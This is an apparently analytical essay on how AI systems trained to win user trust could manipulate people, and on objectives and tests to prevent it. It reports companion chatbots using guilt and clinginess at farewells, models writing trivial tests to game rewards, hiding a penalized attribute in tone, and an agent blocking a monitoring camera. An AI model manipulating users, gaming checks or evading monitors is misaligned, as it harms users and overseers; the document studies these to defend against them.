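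Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree. These definitions give odd results for two of the cases. The patient who knowingly takes the pill would count as persuaded, though nobody has given her a reason to trust the robot. The man who stays up with his chatbot would count as coerced, though he could close the app, and Allen Wood's definition of coercion, which Carroll and colleagues also cite, requires that the victim have only one acceptable option.

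Harm is the hardest axis to apply. According to one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. By that standard, the man with the tablets may not be harmed, because he takes the same tablets and saves ten minutes a day. He would be harmed if an update made the assistant worse, since he no longer checks. A definition of manipulation that required both covertness and harm would exclude his case, which meets neither condition.

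Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation doesn't always involve false beliefs. If they are right, a ban on deception covers only some manipulation, even if manipulation is covert by definition.

### The case that every manipulated person is deceived

The best defence of Kirchner and von Wendt is that the person's false belief is about her own trust. Someone who trusts an assistant usually believes she trusts it because it has served her well. If the real cause is flattery, she is wrong about why she trusts it, even if everything it has told her is true. She may also be wrong about what the assistant is doing. The lonely man whose assistant times its true remarks to make him dependent probably thinks it is trying to help.

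Klenk sets out an argument that all manipulation is deceptive, then attacks its premise that manipulation is always hidden. If manipulation is always hidden, the argument goes, a manipulator must mislead people about his aims or his methods, and doing either is plausibly deception, at least in a broad sense of the word. Robert Goodin reached a similar view in 1980, when he made deception part of his test for manipulation.

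This defence covers many cases, because many kinds of influence would fail if disclosed. A hotel recommendation loses its appeal once the traveller learns of the kickback, and flattery works badly on a person who has just been told it is flattery. Requiring a system to leave no false impression of its aims and methods would rule out much of what people worry about.

But in the broad sense of deception, Klenk includes people who have formed no belief about the manipulator's intentions. A shopper who has never wondered why the milk is at the back of the shop doesn't hold a false belief about it. To count her as deceived, one has to drop B_T p from the formula, and a system could then deceive people simply by not explaining itself. Every assistant constantly leaves things unexplained, since users don't want a reason for each word choice. The rule would need some way to tell which omissions matter,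 and the obvious candidates are those that hide manipulation, so the rule would depend on the concept it was supposed to replace.

The defence also works for some cases of pressure, but not all. Guilt usually comes with the thought that one has done something wrong, so if the man feels guilty about going to bed, he may falsely believe that he is wronging the chatbot. But feelings often persist without the corresponding belief. Someone can be afraid of a house spider while knowing that it is harmless, and the man can find it hard to log off while knowing that he owes a chatbot nothing.

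### Manipulation in the open

The defence fails if people can be manipulated while knowing what is going on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a teenager who nags for a new phone has an obvious aim and method. The parent who finally buys the phone isn't wrong about either. Guilt trips often work the same way, because the person who gives in usually knows what the other wants. Gregory Whitfield replies that a manipulator only needs to be able to plausibly deny his intentions, but nagging seems no less effective when the intention is undeniable.

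A defender can answer that open influence isn't manipulation. This answer rests on what Klenk calls the demarcation dilemma. Open manipulation seems impossible, because if people see the influence and go along willingly, it isn't clear what is wrong with it, and if they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion.

The dilemma leaves out cases like that of the man with the tablets. He isn't forced to stop checking, because he could go on, but he doesn't stop willingly either, because he would rather have been left alone to decide. Much social pressure works this way, making a choice slightly more tiresome or embarrassing each time until people stop making it.

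His case is also awkward for the defence because he has no relevant false beliefs. He knows the assistant's record, what it was doing and why he stopped checking. His trust is even calibrated, but it is unwarranted because he would trust the assistant just as much if its next update made it worse. The same is true of the patient who took the pill, except that her trust probably isn't calibrated.

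Some people will say that nobody has manipulated her, since she agreed to take the drug. Suppose instead that she had refused, and the robot had injected her while truthfully explaining what it was doing. This is much closer to what Kirchner and von Wendt had in mind when they mentioned drugging people. The robot has assaulted her, and a designer would certainly want to forbid that, but an honesty rule doesn't cover it because she has no false belief. Whether the robot's action counts as manipulation or coercion makes no difference to the reward, because her trust goes up either way.

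### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

Some of the most popular companion chatbots put emotional pressure on people who try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers classified the app's reply, collecting 200 replies per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies used these tactics. The test doesn't show whether the companies wrote this behaviour into the apps or the models learned it in training.

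The researchers then measured whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a friendly goodbye or with one of five messages taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the five messages or a neutral reply and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

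| Reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards (seconds) | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| It protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
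| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Some of these messages are false. A chatbot doesn't exist solely for one of its users, and it probably doesn't need anybody. The arm-grabbing is also literally false, but it is role play that no adult would believe. The protest that the user is leaving already is mostly a question. The promise of one more thing is true as long as the chatbot then says something, and that message kept people longest. The message with the clearest falsehood kept them for the shortest time of the five, though still far longer than an ordinary goodbye.

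The reasons people stayed also count against the view that they were deceived. If they had believed that Jessie would suffer, guilt should explain some of the extra conversation, but it explained none of it for any tactic. Curiosity explained part of the effect of promising one more thing, while enjoyment explained none of the effects. For all five tactics, anger explained part of the increase in messages people sent, apparently because they wrote back to object, but it did not explain the extra time they spent. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but did not change expected enjoyment. The promise worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

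De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely. One wrote, "You can't stop me". These people could see that the chatbot was trying to keep them, and they were still talking to it. Their staying is hard to describe as either willing agreement or coercion, which is some evidence that the demarcation dilemma leaves out a real kind of influence.

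The experiments measured how long people stayed, not how much they trusted the chatbot. Guilt may matter more after months with a companion chatbot than after fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar one. Part of the difference is also just normal conversation, because "one more thing" invites a reply and an ordinary goodbye doesn't. Friends say it to each other without manipulating anyone. But a chatbot that says it at every goodbye probably isn't doing so because it has just remembered something, and participants rated all five messages as more manipulative than the neutral reply.

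If a trust objective counted interactions, Jessie would score higher when a person says goodbye and then sends four angry or curious messages than when a person logs off satisfied.

### What a rule of honesty misses

How much manipulation an honesty rule prohibits depends on its wording. A ban on false statements covers the false credential. A ban on causing false beliefs also covers the selective truths, unless the user already knows the full record. If that ban includes false beliefs about the system's aims and about why people trust it, it also covers hidden flattery and the well-timed remarks to the lonely man. None of these bans covers the open use of guilt or the drug, or the pressure on the man with the tablets.

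A system could even satisfy the strictest version by announcing what it is about to do. It could tell the man that every time he checks, it will ask whether he believes it, because this tends to make people stop checking. The warning would make some people more determined to check, but others would still be worn down.

Kirchner and von Wendt could reply that they meant "deception" in a wider sense that includes drugs and pressure. In the comments on their post, von Wendt suggested defining trust to exclude whatever people feel under force, drugs or hypnosis. Either definition would cover these cases, but only by adding a rule against manipulation and calling it part of honesty or trust. Somebody would still have to specify which kinds of pressure the rule forbids.

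The wider definition also loses the support of their main argument, that the risk of exposure makes honesty advantageous, because open pressure has nothing to expose. Users' resentment can still deter such pressure, but the companion experiments suggest that only some kinds provoke it. Needy or controlling messages made people much more inclined to drop the app. Messages that promised one more thing kept people longest and made them no more inclined to drop it than a neutral reply did. A system trained to keep its users' goodwill over many years might therefore stop sending needy or controlling messages but continue to promise one more thing.

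Training a system only against lies could move it from lying to steering users, much as filtering the training data did with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant.

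## Writing the ban on manipulation into the objective

Some developers already have written rules that prohibit more than lying. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its assistant to behave, Claude should change people's minds only through "legitimate epistemic actions", such as sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. It may appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it mustn't exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

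These rules cover most of what an honesty rule misses. Anthropic counts "selective emphasis" as a form of deception, so the ten true stories about the health assistant's successes would break the rules. Using guilt to get a man to go to bed would also break them, because guilt has no bearing on whether he should. So would asking the man with the tablets whether he still doesn't believe the assistant, because the question gives him no evidence about the tablets. Anthropic's definition of manipulation rules out less than its list of permitted methods does, because it requires influencing people by illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". The man with the tablets thinks about the question each time, so the definition may not rule it out, though the list does.

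Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Claude can also give emotional support to a person who relies on it for that, but it should show that it cares about the person having other support too.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "our formal framework for model behavior". *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced one edition, says OpenAI's models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". It adds that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, within OpenAI's platform-wide limits. The developer of a companion app may have a commercial reason to allow some steering, so a rule against it protects the app's users only if developers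 can't override it. Anthropic also lets businesses adjust Claude's behaviour, but they can't tell it to use deceptive tactics that could harm users.

### What the rules leave to judgement

Claude has to judge which methods are legitimate, which appeals to emotion are relevant, and what a user would endorse on reflection. Anthropic leaves these questions open on purpose. It generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. It makes a partial exception for honesty, which it wants to work almost like an absolute constraint.

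Anthropic also says that clear rules make more sense when individual judgement may not be robust enough. A trust objective creates this risk, because a system that gains from winning trust also gains from judging its own methods legitimate. Williams and colleagues' model similarly justified harmful replies as good for the user.

Written rules also have to affect training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create training data and to rank responses. A ranking turns the rules into a reward, which is combined with any other rewards the developer uses. If those include users' clicks or ratings, as in the GPT-4o update, the ranking has to outweigh them. The judge that ranks the responses also has to detect manipulation, which the preference model tested by Sharma and colleagues mostly failed to do.

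### Penalizing trust that the evidence doesn't justify

A designer can measure how far a reply moves the user's trust and penalize the system for any movement that the evidence doesn't justify, instead of asking a judge whether the reply is manipulative. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops a similar penalty for systems that choose which posts or videos people see. A recommender that maximizes long-term engagement can increase it by changing its users' tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

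Let r(u) be the value of the items a user picks, judged by her present tastes u. The researchers also judge the same items by two baselines. One is u₀, her tastes at the start. The other is uₙ, the tastes she would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which serves as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalty for departing from a baseline is the gap between the two valuations. If the designer subtracts a third of each gap from engagement, the objective becomes

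r(u) − ⅓[r(u) − r(u₀)] − ⅓[r(u) − r(uₙ)] = ⅓[r(u) + r(u₀) + r(uₙ)].

The recommender therefore does best by recommending items that the user likes now, would have liked at the start, and would have liked if it had not influenced her tastes.

Nobody can observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen. The model predicted how tastes would change under a new recommender before anyone deployed it. This required an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. They tested the method on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. The table shows the total value of the chosen items over ten rounds when the recommenders trained directly on these users.

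| Recommender | By present tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users were watching things their original tastes gave them no reason to want. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and led users to watch things that did fit their original tastes.

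The penalty worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users. The model correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but it scored the unpenalized one, the kind the penalty was meant to prevent, at more than twice its true value. Summed over the three valuations, the unpenalized recommender trained this way scored 3.36 by the users' true tastes and 7.17 by the model's estimate. The penalized one scored 15.52 and 15.15. The researchers had also built the simulation so that a recommender would gain by changing users' tastes, which may not be true of every real service.

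### Choosing a baseline for trust

To apply the same idea to trust, a designer would subtract

w × (trust gained − trust the evidence justifies),

where w is a weight, whenever the difference is positive. She then has to decide how to measure the second term.

Suppose a user starts with a trust level of 0.5, and a fair audit shows that the assistant is right 70% of the time. A plain account of the audit raises her trust to 0.7, while the same account with flattery raises it to 0.9. If the baseline is her initial trust, the objective penalizes a rise of 0.2 for the plain account and 0.4 for the flattering one, so it penalizes the assistant for informing her. If the baseline is the trust the audit justifies, the plain account gets no penalty and the flattering one is penalized for the extra 0.2. Carroll and colleagues had the same worry about using initial tastes as the baseline, because they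 didn't want a recommender that tried to keep people from changing.

One way to estimate justified trust is to show the same facts in neutral wording to a comparison group and measure how much their trust changes. This removes the effect of flattery but not of selection, because people who read the health assistant's ten success stories in neutral wording would still see only successes. The comparison group should instead see a random sample of the assistant's 400 cases, including some of the 60 mistakes. Random recommendations serve the same purpose in Carroll and colleagues' study, since they take away the recommender's control over what the user sees.

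Even a random sample measures only the trust that people would have, which may be too high or too low. If the comparison group distrusts all software, the objective will penalize an assistant that raises a user's trust to the correct level. The designer could instead use the assistant's audited accuracy as the baseline, but only for tasks with right answers.

### Cutting the path through trust

Another approach leaves the system able to change users' trust but removes any reward it would get for doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) developed it for "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are one example, and trust also fits the description well.

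They start with a causal influence diagram, in which an incentive appears as a path of arrows from the system's action to its reward. For an assistant with a trust objective, the main paths are

reply → task result → reward

reply → user's trust → reward

reply → user's trust → task result → reward.

The third path exists because a user who trusts advice is more likely to follow it. Two of the three paths therefore run through trust.

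A path-specific objective ignores reward that comes through causal paths the designer chooses to exclude, in this case those that run through user trust. The designer picks a default reply, such as a plain answer, and estimates how much the user would trust the assistant after receiving it. She then scores each possible reply by its other effects, with trust held at that level. If a is the reply, d is the default and Z(a) is the trust that follows a, the ordinary objective maximizes the reward R(a, Z(a)) and the path-specific one maximizes R(a, Z(d)). The reply can still change trust, but the change doesn't affect the score because Z(d) doesn't depend on a.

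Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default. The most principled is to simulate what would have happened under a policy that people already consider trustworthy. A designer who can't do that can use a rule for how the delicate thing usually develops, or assume it stays at its present level. The estimate must not depend on the system's action, because that would reopen the path.

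In the first test, a simulated agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores every route as if pushing him left him in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long route. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route. An assistant trained this way could adapt to a user's trust, for example by giving shorter explanations to someone who already trusts it, without any incentive to increase that trust.

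### One choice under each method

Suppose an assistant can give a plain answer or a flattering one. The plain answer has a task value of 6 and gains 1 through trust, all of it justified. The flattering answer has a task value of 5 and gains 4 through trust, none of it justified.

| Objective | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task value plus trust | 7 | 9 |
| Trust path removed | 6 | 5 |
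| Penalty of 0.4 per unjustified point | 7 | 7.4 |
| Penalty of 1 per unjustified point | 7 | 5 |

Flattery scores better under the original objective, but not once the designer removes the trust path. The penalty prevents flattery from scoring better if 9 − 4w is less than 7, so w must be above 0.5. If the designer detects only one of the four unjustified points, w must be above 2.

A high weight makes false alarms more harmful. Suppose an excellent answer has a task value of 8 and gains 3 through trust because the user can see that it works. If the designer wrongly treats those 3 points as unjustified, a weight of 2 cuts the answer's total from 11 to 5, and the merely adequate plain answer scores higher. Removing the trust path avoids this mistake because nobody has to separate justified from unjustified trust. But it also removes the reward for earning trust honestly. If two answers have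 the same task value and only one includes a fair sample of the assistant's past mistakes, the assistant has no reason to prefer that one.

In this example, a designer could remove the path by deleting trust from the reward. That isn't enough when trust also affects the task result. Suppose the reward counts only how much the advice helps. The plain advice is worth 10 points to a user who follows it, and she follows it 60% of the time. The flattering version leaves out a warning and is worth 8, but she follows it 90% of the time. The flattering version therefore averages 7.2 points and the plain advice 6, even though the reward doesn't include trust. If the designer holds trust at a default level where the user would follow either version half the time, the plain advice averages 5 points and the flattering version 4.

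The user in this example does better on average with the flattery, and using the path-specific objective removes the incentive but loses that benefit. The designer also has to know how well the flattering advice would have worked if it hadn't raised her trust, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that once effects run over more than one step, experiments alone generally can't determine such figures, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. A thumbs-up has the same problem, since it comes from a user who has already read the flattery.

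### Shorter planning

An assistant could manipulate a user slowly, spending thirty conversations making them feel understood and then recommending an expensive subscription in the next one. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the earlier conversations credit for the sale. To stop this, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which trains each step only on its own reward. The non-myopic approval is a reward that an overseer adds for steps that seem likely to be useful later, without seeing how they turn out. The system can then learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

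The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model.

- Writing code. The model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. It scored well on them and badly on hidden, thorough ones. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.
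- Deciding on loans. The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer and penalized any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide it in the tone. It described one applicant's finances favourably when she was Welsh and doubtfully when she was English. The MONA model didn't use nationality.
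- Pushing boxes. A simulated agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task once it saw this happen. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in a second box. The MONA agent pushed in one.

In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but under ordinary training the model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, so the penalty probably didn't teach it to hide it. The researchers also gave the code-writing model an artificial starting point by telling it to be a bad programmer, so that training could improve it.

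MONA fails if the overseer's approval depends on outcomes. When the researchers based approval of a rewritten loan application on the loan decision made by a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals came back. This is a problem for a designer who wants to use delayed ratings to discourage flattery, because those ratings bring outcomes back into the reward. Farquhar and colleagues prefer approval given in advance, with other methods for catching bad behaviour within a single step. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

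Their case for short-sighted training can be reconciled with Kirchner and von Wendt's argument that short-sightedness makes a trust-maximizer more deceptive, because the effect depends on whether trust is itself the reward. If an assistant is rewarded for sales, trust is only a means to a later sale, and short-sighted training removes the reason to build it up. If the assistant is rewarded for trust after every reply, flattery raises the reward immediately, and short-sighted training removes only the later penalty for being exposed. MONA amounts to a discount factor of zero, at which honesty can't earn the higher reward in the earlier model. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't solve sycophancy within a single response. In the example of the two answers, flattery would still score higher, 9 to 7, unless the overseer recognized it and withheld approval.

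*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that planning further ahead can make a system either more or less likely to manipulate users. In one example, a recommender can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It loses 100 points at first, because Bob dislikes the material, then gains 100 points in each later period, because he comes to want it. The recommender gains more than it loses only if it looks at least three periods ahead. Clickbait, by contrast, gets a click now but erodes the user's trust in later recommendations, so only a short-sighted system would choose it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

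### Influence without an incentive

A system can change people even if it gains nothing by doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found this in their second test, which simulated an article recommendation service. Its users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and those who got good recommendations used the service more. A path-specific objective that treated users' preferences as delicate slowed the change in preferences without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. Preferences still drifted because accurate recommendations show people the same topics repeatedly, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

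The method is therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people are used to influences from many directions. Trust in a chatbot is probably less stable, at least for someone who talks to it every night and to few other people. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer, the models also became more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, although the training didn't reward agreement or trust. Cutting the path through trust wouldn't have prevented this, but a penalty might have, because it applies to the change whatever caused it.

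The designers of the article service also had to decide what counted as delicate. They protected users' preferences but allowed the system to build users' loyalty, assuming that it is fine to win loyalty through good service. Trust is at least as similar to loyalty as it is to preferences. If a designer treats trust as delicate, the system gets no credit for earning it through good service, but if she doesn't, the system can benefit from trust won by any means, including manipulation.

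### Which version of the user decides

A designer could ask users which kinds of influence to allow, but influence can change their answers. Before Bob became a conspiracy theorist, he never wanted to see conspiracy material, and afterwards he always did. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight objectives for people whose preferences can change, and finds that each one either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical. The table shows five of them.

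| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | The system holds her to views she has good reason to change |
| That of the person she would have become without the system | The system gets no credit for helping her do better than that |
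| Every version of her must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often the system can only do nothing |

Training on human ratings resembles the second of these, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. Using the user's initial judgement can also make her less like the person she was, though it seems safer. In an example the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even after he came to hate it.

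The researchers also point out that the numbers in such an example don't show whether the influence was legitimate. Bob's figures could equally describe a student who resents a subject at first and later loves it. They could also describe a patient who distrusts a medical assistant in January, trusts it in December and is glad of the change. Her ratings could be the same whether the assistant won her trust by giving good advice or by making her feel guilty. Someone has to state which kinds of influence are legitimate, and Anthropic's list of evidence, demonstrations and arguments is one attempt to do so.

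The last objective in the table is meant to avoid that decision. It allows influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. A tutor who teaches a willing student to read might pass. It isn't obvious what inaction means for a chatbot, since a user who got no answer might call a doctor or do nothing. Every version also has a veto, so if a bad experience could turn a user against all chatbots, that version of him would block even an honest assistant with an excellent record. The designer can leave that version out, but then she is deciding which versions of him count.

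## Testing whether a system earned the trust it has

Training doesn't always do what the designer planned, so people may still end up trusting an assistant for its charm even if the designer penalized unjustified trust or removed the reward for it. Asking users how much they trust the finished assistant won't reveal this. A reviewer has to find out what their trust depends on. She can change the possible causes of trust, tell users about them, ask again once any impairment or pressure has gone, and look separately at the users who are easiest to influence. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

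### The cause test

Warranted trust would fall if the system got worse, so the reviewer makes it worse and measures how trust changes. She prepares two sets of answers to the same questions, one 90% right and the other 50% right, and writes each set in both a plain style and a warm one. She then randomly assigns each person to one of the four combinations. After learning whether some of the answers were right, participants estimate what share of the assistant's next answers will be right.

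| | Plain style | Warm style | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 50% of the time | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.75 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Effect of reliability | +0.20 | +0.10 | |

On average, reliability adds 0.15 and warmth adds 0.10. That isn't enough to call the result a pass, because the comparison depends on how large a difference in reliability the reviewer chose. If the worse answers had been 80% right, reliability would probably have added only about 0.04 and warmth about 0.06.

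People trust a warm assistant that is wrong half the time (0.70) nearly as much as a plain one that is right 90% of the time (0.75). This is the most worrying result, and the averages also obscure it. Reliability makes half as much difference to trust in the warm style as in the plain one. Manzini and colleagues cite research suggesting that human-like behaviour can make up for low reliability, which would produce this pattern. A reviewer who tested only the reliable assistants would have missed it, and warmth would have looked like an improvement because it raises trust from 0.75 to 0.80, closer to the true reliability of 0.90.

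The assistant passes if trust falls by at least half as much as reliability in both styles, and if the style changes trust in the unreliable answers by no more than 0.05. Reliability falls by 0.40, so trust must fall by at least 0.20. It does in the plain style, but it falls by only 0.10 in the warm style. Warmth also raises trust in the unreliable answers by 0.15, so the assistant fails both criteria. Another reviewer might choose different limits, but she should choose them before she sees the results.

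She also needs more participants than she would to measure only the average effects. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, 400 people are enough to measure each average effect to within about 0.05. But warmth weakens the effect of reliability by 0.10, and with 400 people she can measure that weakening only to within 0.10. She would need 1,600 to measure it to within 0.05.

She should rewrite a fixed set of answers instead of comparing a warm model with a plain one, because the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained also made more mistakes. However, fixed answers don't show how the assistant adapts to a particular person. A pass also rules out only the causes she varied, so the assistant might still win trust by mentioning only its successes.

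Reliability is only part of trustworthiness. An evaluator could compare a travel assistant that takes commission from hotels with one that doesn't. Travellers can't see the commission, so they would probably trust both equally, and the assistant that takes it would fail the test. Changing how it talks to them wouldn't fix that, but publishing an auditor's report on its commissions might.

### The disclosure test

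Once the reviewer knows something about why people trust the assistant, she can tell them and ask about their trust again. The idea comes from a moral test for trust that the philosopher Annette Baier proposed in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In her example, a husband leaves the care of the children to his wife. He may be relying on her love for them, or on her fear of what he would do if she let him down. She may be relying on their shared concern for the children, or on her skill at hiding things from him.

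When people learn that someone is relying on their love or shared concern, those feelings usually survive, but fear and gullibility usually don't. If the wife realizes that her husband is counting on her fear, she has a reason to look for ways around him, and if he realizes that she is counting on his blindness, he becomes more observant. Baier concludes that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either person relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about the reliance.

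For the assistant in the first example, the reviewer could tell users that people trust it almost as much when half its answers are wrong, as long as it sounds warm. Any notice about an AI system might lower trust a little, so a comparison group should read an equally long notice about something irrelevant, such as where the company has its offices. Suppose trust falls from 0.80 to 0.60 among users who read the disclosure and from 0.80 to 0.75 in the comparison group. The content of the disclosure then lowered trust by 0.15. The assistant passes if trust falls by about the same amount in both groups.

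People who learn that something has charmed them may overreact and start rejecting its correct answers, so the 0.15 doesn't measure how much trust the assistant failed to earn. The wording of the notice also matters. "We trained this assistant to give answers that people like" is true of both a flatterer and an assistant that has learned to explain things clearly. Someone independent should write the notice and describe the specific method, and the reviewer should try more than one version.

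Baier doubted that people should use her test very often. She wrote that trust "is a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", even when the roots are healthy, and suggested leaving it alone unless there is already some distrust. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, there may be a point beyond which the more a person monitors someone, the less she trusts them. This is a serious problem for a married couple, because the test could damage the only relationship they have to inspect, but a reviewer can test a few hundred paid volunteers without disturbing everybody else's trust.

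Some bad trust survives disclosure, which is a harder objection. Baier assumed that most people resent others relying on their fear or ignorance, and admitted that "horrendous" forms of trust could pass if people don't resent this. The man who stopped checking his tablets already knows that the assistant wore him down. The patient who took the care robot's pill heard exactly what it would do. Neither would learn anything from the notice, so their trust would pass. Although the test is good at finding hidden influence, it often misses influence that people already know about.

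Baier also saw that her test barely applies to brief encounters, and that it treats each relationship as if it involved only two people. A woman may trust an assistant mainly because her sister does. Telling her how the assistant talks to its users would then leave out the cause of her trust, unless the way it talks is what won her sister's trust.

### The recovery test

If a pill makes a patient trust a robot, a reviewer can ask her whether she still trusts the robot after the pill wears off. The reviewer can also ask people who were drunk, exhausted or under pressure when they used a system whether they still trust it once that has passed.

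People who consult an assistant late at night, in distress, might rate their trust in it at 0.85 at the time and 0.60 a week later, when they are rested. Their early trust may have been justified despite the drop, because a frightened person can have good reason to rely on an accurate assistant. To test this, the reviewer needs to compare them with people who were in the same state but used a plainer version of the assistant with the same information.

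| | Trust that night | Trust a week later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant under review | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| A plainer version | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The assistant's manner accounts for 0.15 of the fall in trust. The manner also seems to have backfired, because rested people trust this assistant slightly less than the plain one. To pass, the assistant should lose no more trust than the plain version as people recover. Both versions have to be safe to give to distressed people, which limits how bad a version the reviewer can test.

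She should choose participants by their condition, not by how much they trusted the assistant, because people who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one next time, even if nothing has changed. Participants may also have forgotten much of what the assistant said, so she should show them the conversation before asking whether they would still follow its advice.

Some people never recover, such as those with advanced dementia, and others can't get away from the pressure. A clerk can rate an assistant honestly once her manager leaves, but a woman with a controlling husband may never be able to answer in private. If the pressure comes from the assistant, the user needs a break from the assistant. The man with the tablets could spend two weeks using only the leaflet. If he went back to checking the assistant's answers afterwards, that would suggest his trust had depended on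 the pressure. If he didn't, he might trust the assistant or just be in the habit of not checking.

The recovery test also misses influence that has changed what people believe. Most of the Claude users who had come to believe something false still believed it, and a night's sleep wouldn't have changed that.

### The group test

Williams and colleagues' model learned to mislead 2% of its simulated users and treat the rest properly. This would barely change an average over all users. If warmth raises trust in unreliable answers by 0.45 among 2% of users and by 0.02 among the others, the average increase is 0.03, which is within the limit of 0.05 even though the assistant has won over the susceptible users almost completely.

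The reviewer should therefore report every test separately for the people most likely to be susceptible, such as those who consult the assistant about nearly every decision, and require each group to meet the same limits as everyone else. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only about 20 from the 2%, which is enough to measure the effect of warmth to within about 0.22. Measuring it to within 0.05 takes 400 of them. Finding that many at random would take a sample of 20,000, so recruiting them directly is easier. Giving bad advice to people who are likely to follow it is also dangerous, so the test questions have to be harmless, which makes the results less informative about medical or financial advice.

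Nationality can matter as much as vulnerability. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Google's Gemini 3 Pro could influence 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed significantly from each other in only 5 of 14. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action, such as giving up part of a bonus, but less likely to become firmer in their beliefs, so measuring only beliefs would have made them seem harder to influence.

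Testing many groups creates false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false failure in each, a harmless assistant has a 64% chance of failing at least once. The reviewer should name a few groups in advance and retest any surprising failure with new participants. Because this can miss harm to groups nobody thought of, auditors can also read the conversations with wrong answers in which trust rose most, regardless of who the users were.

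### Published evaluations of manipulation

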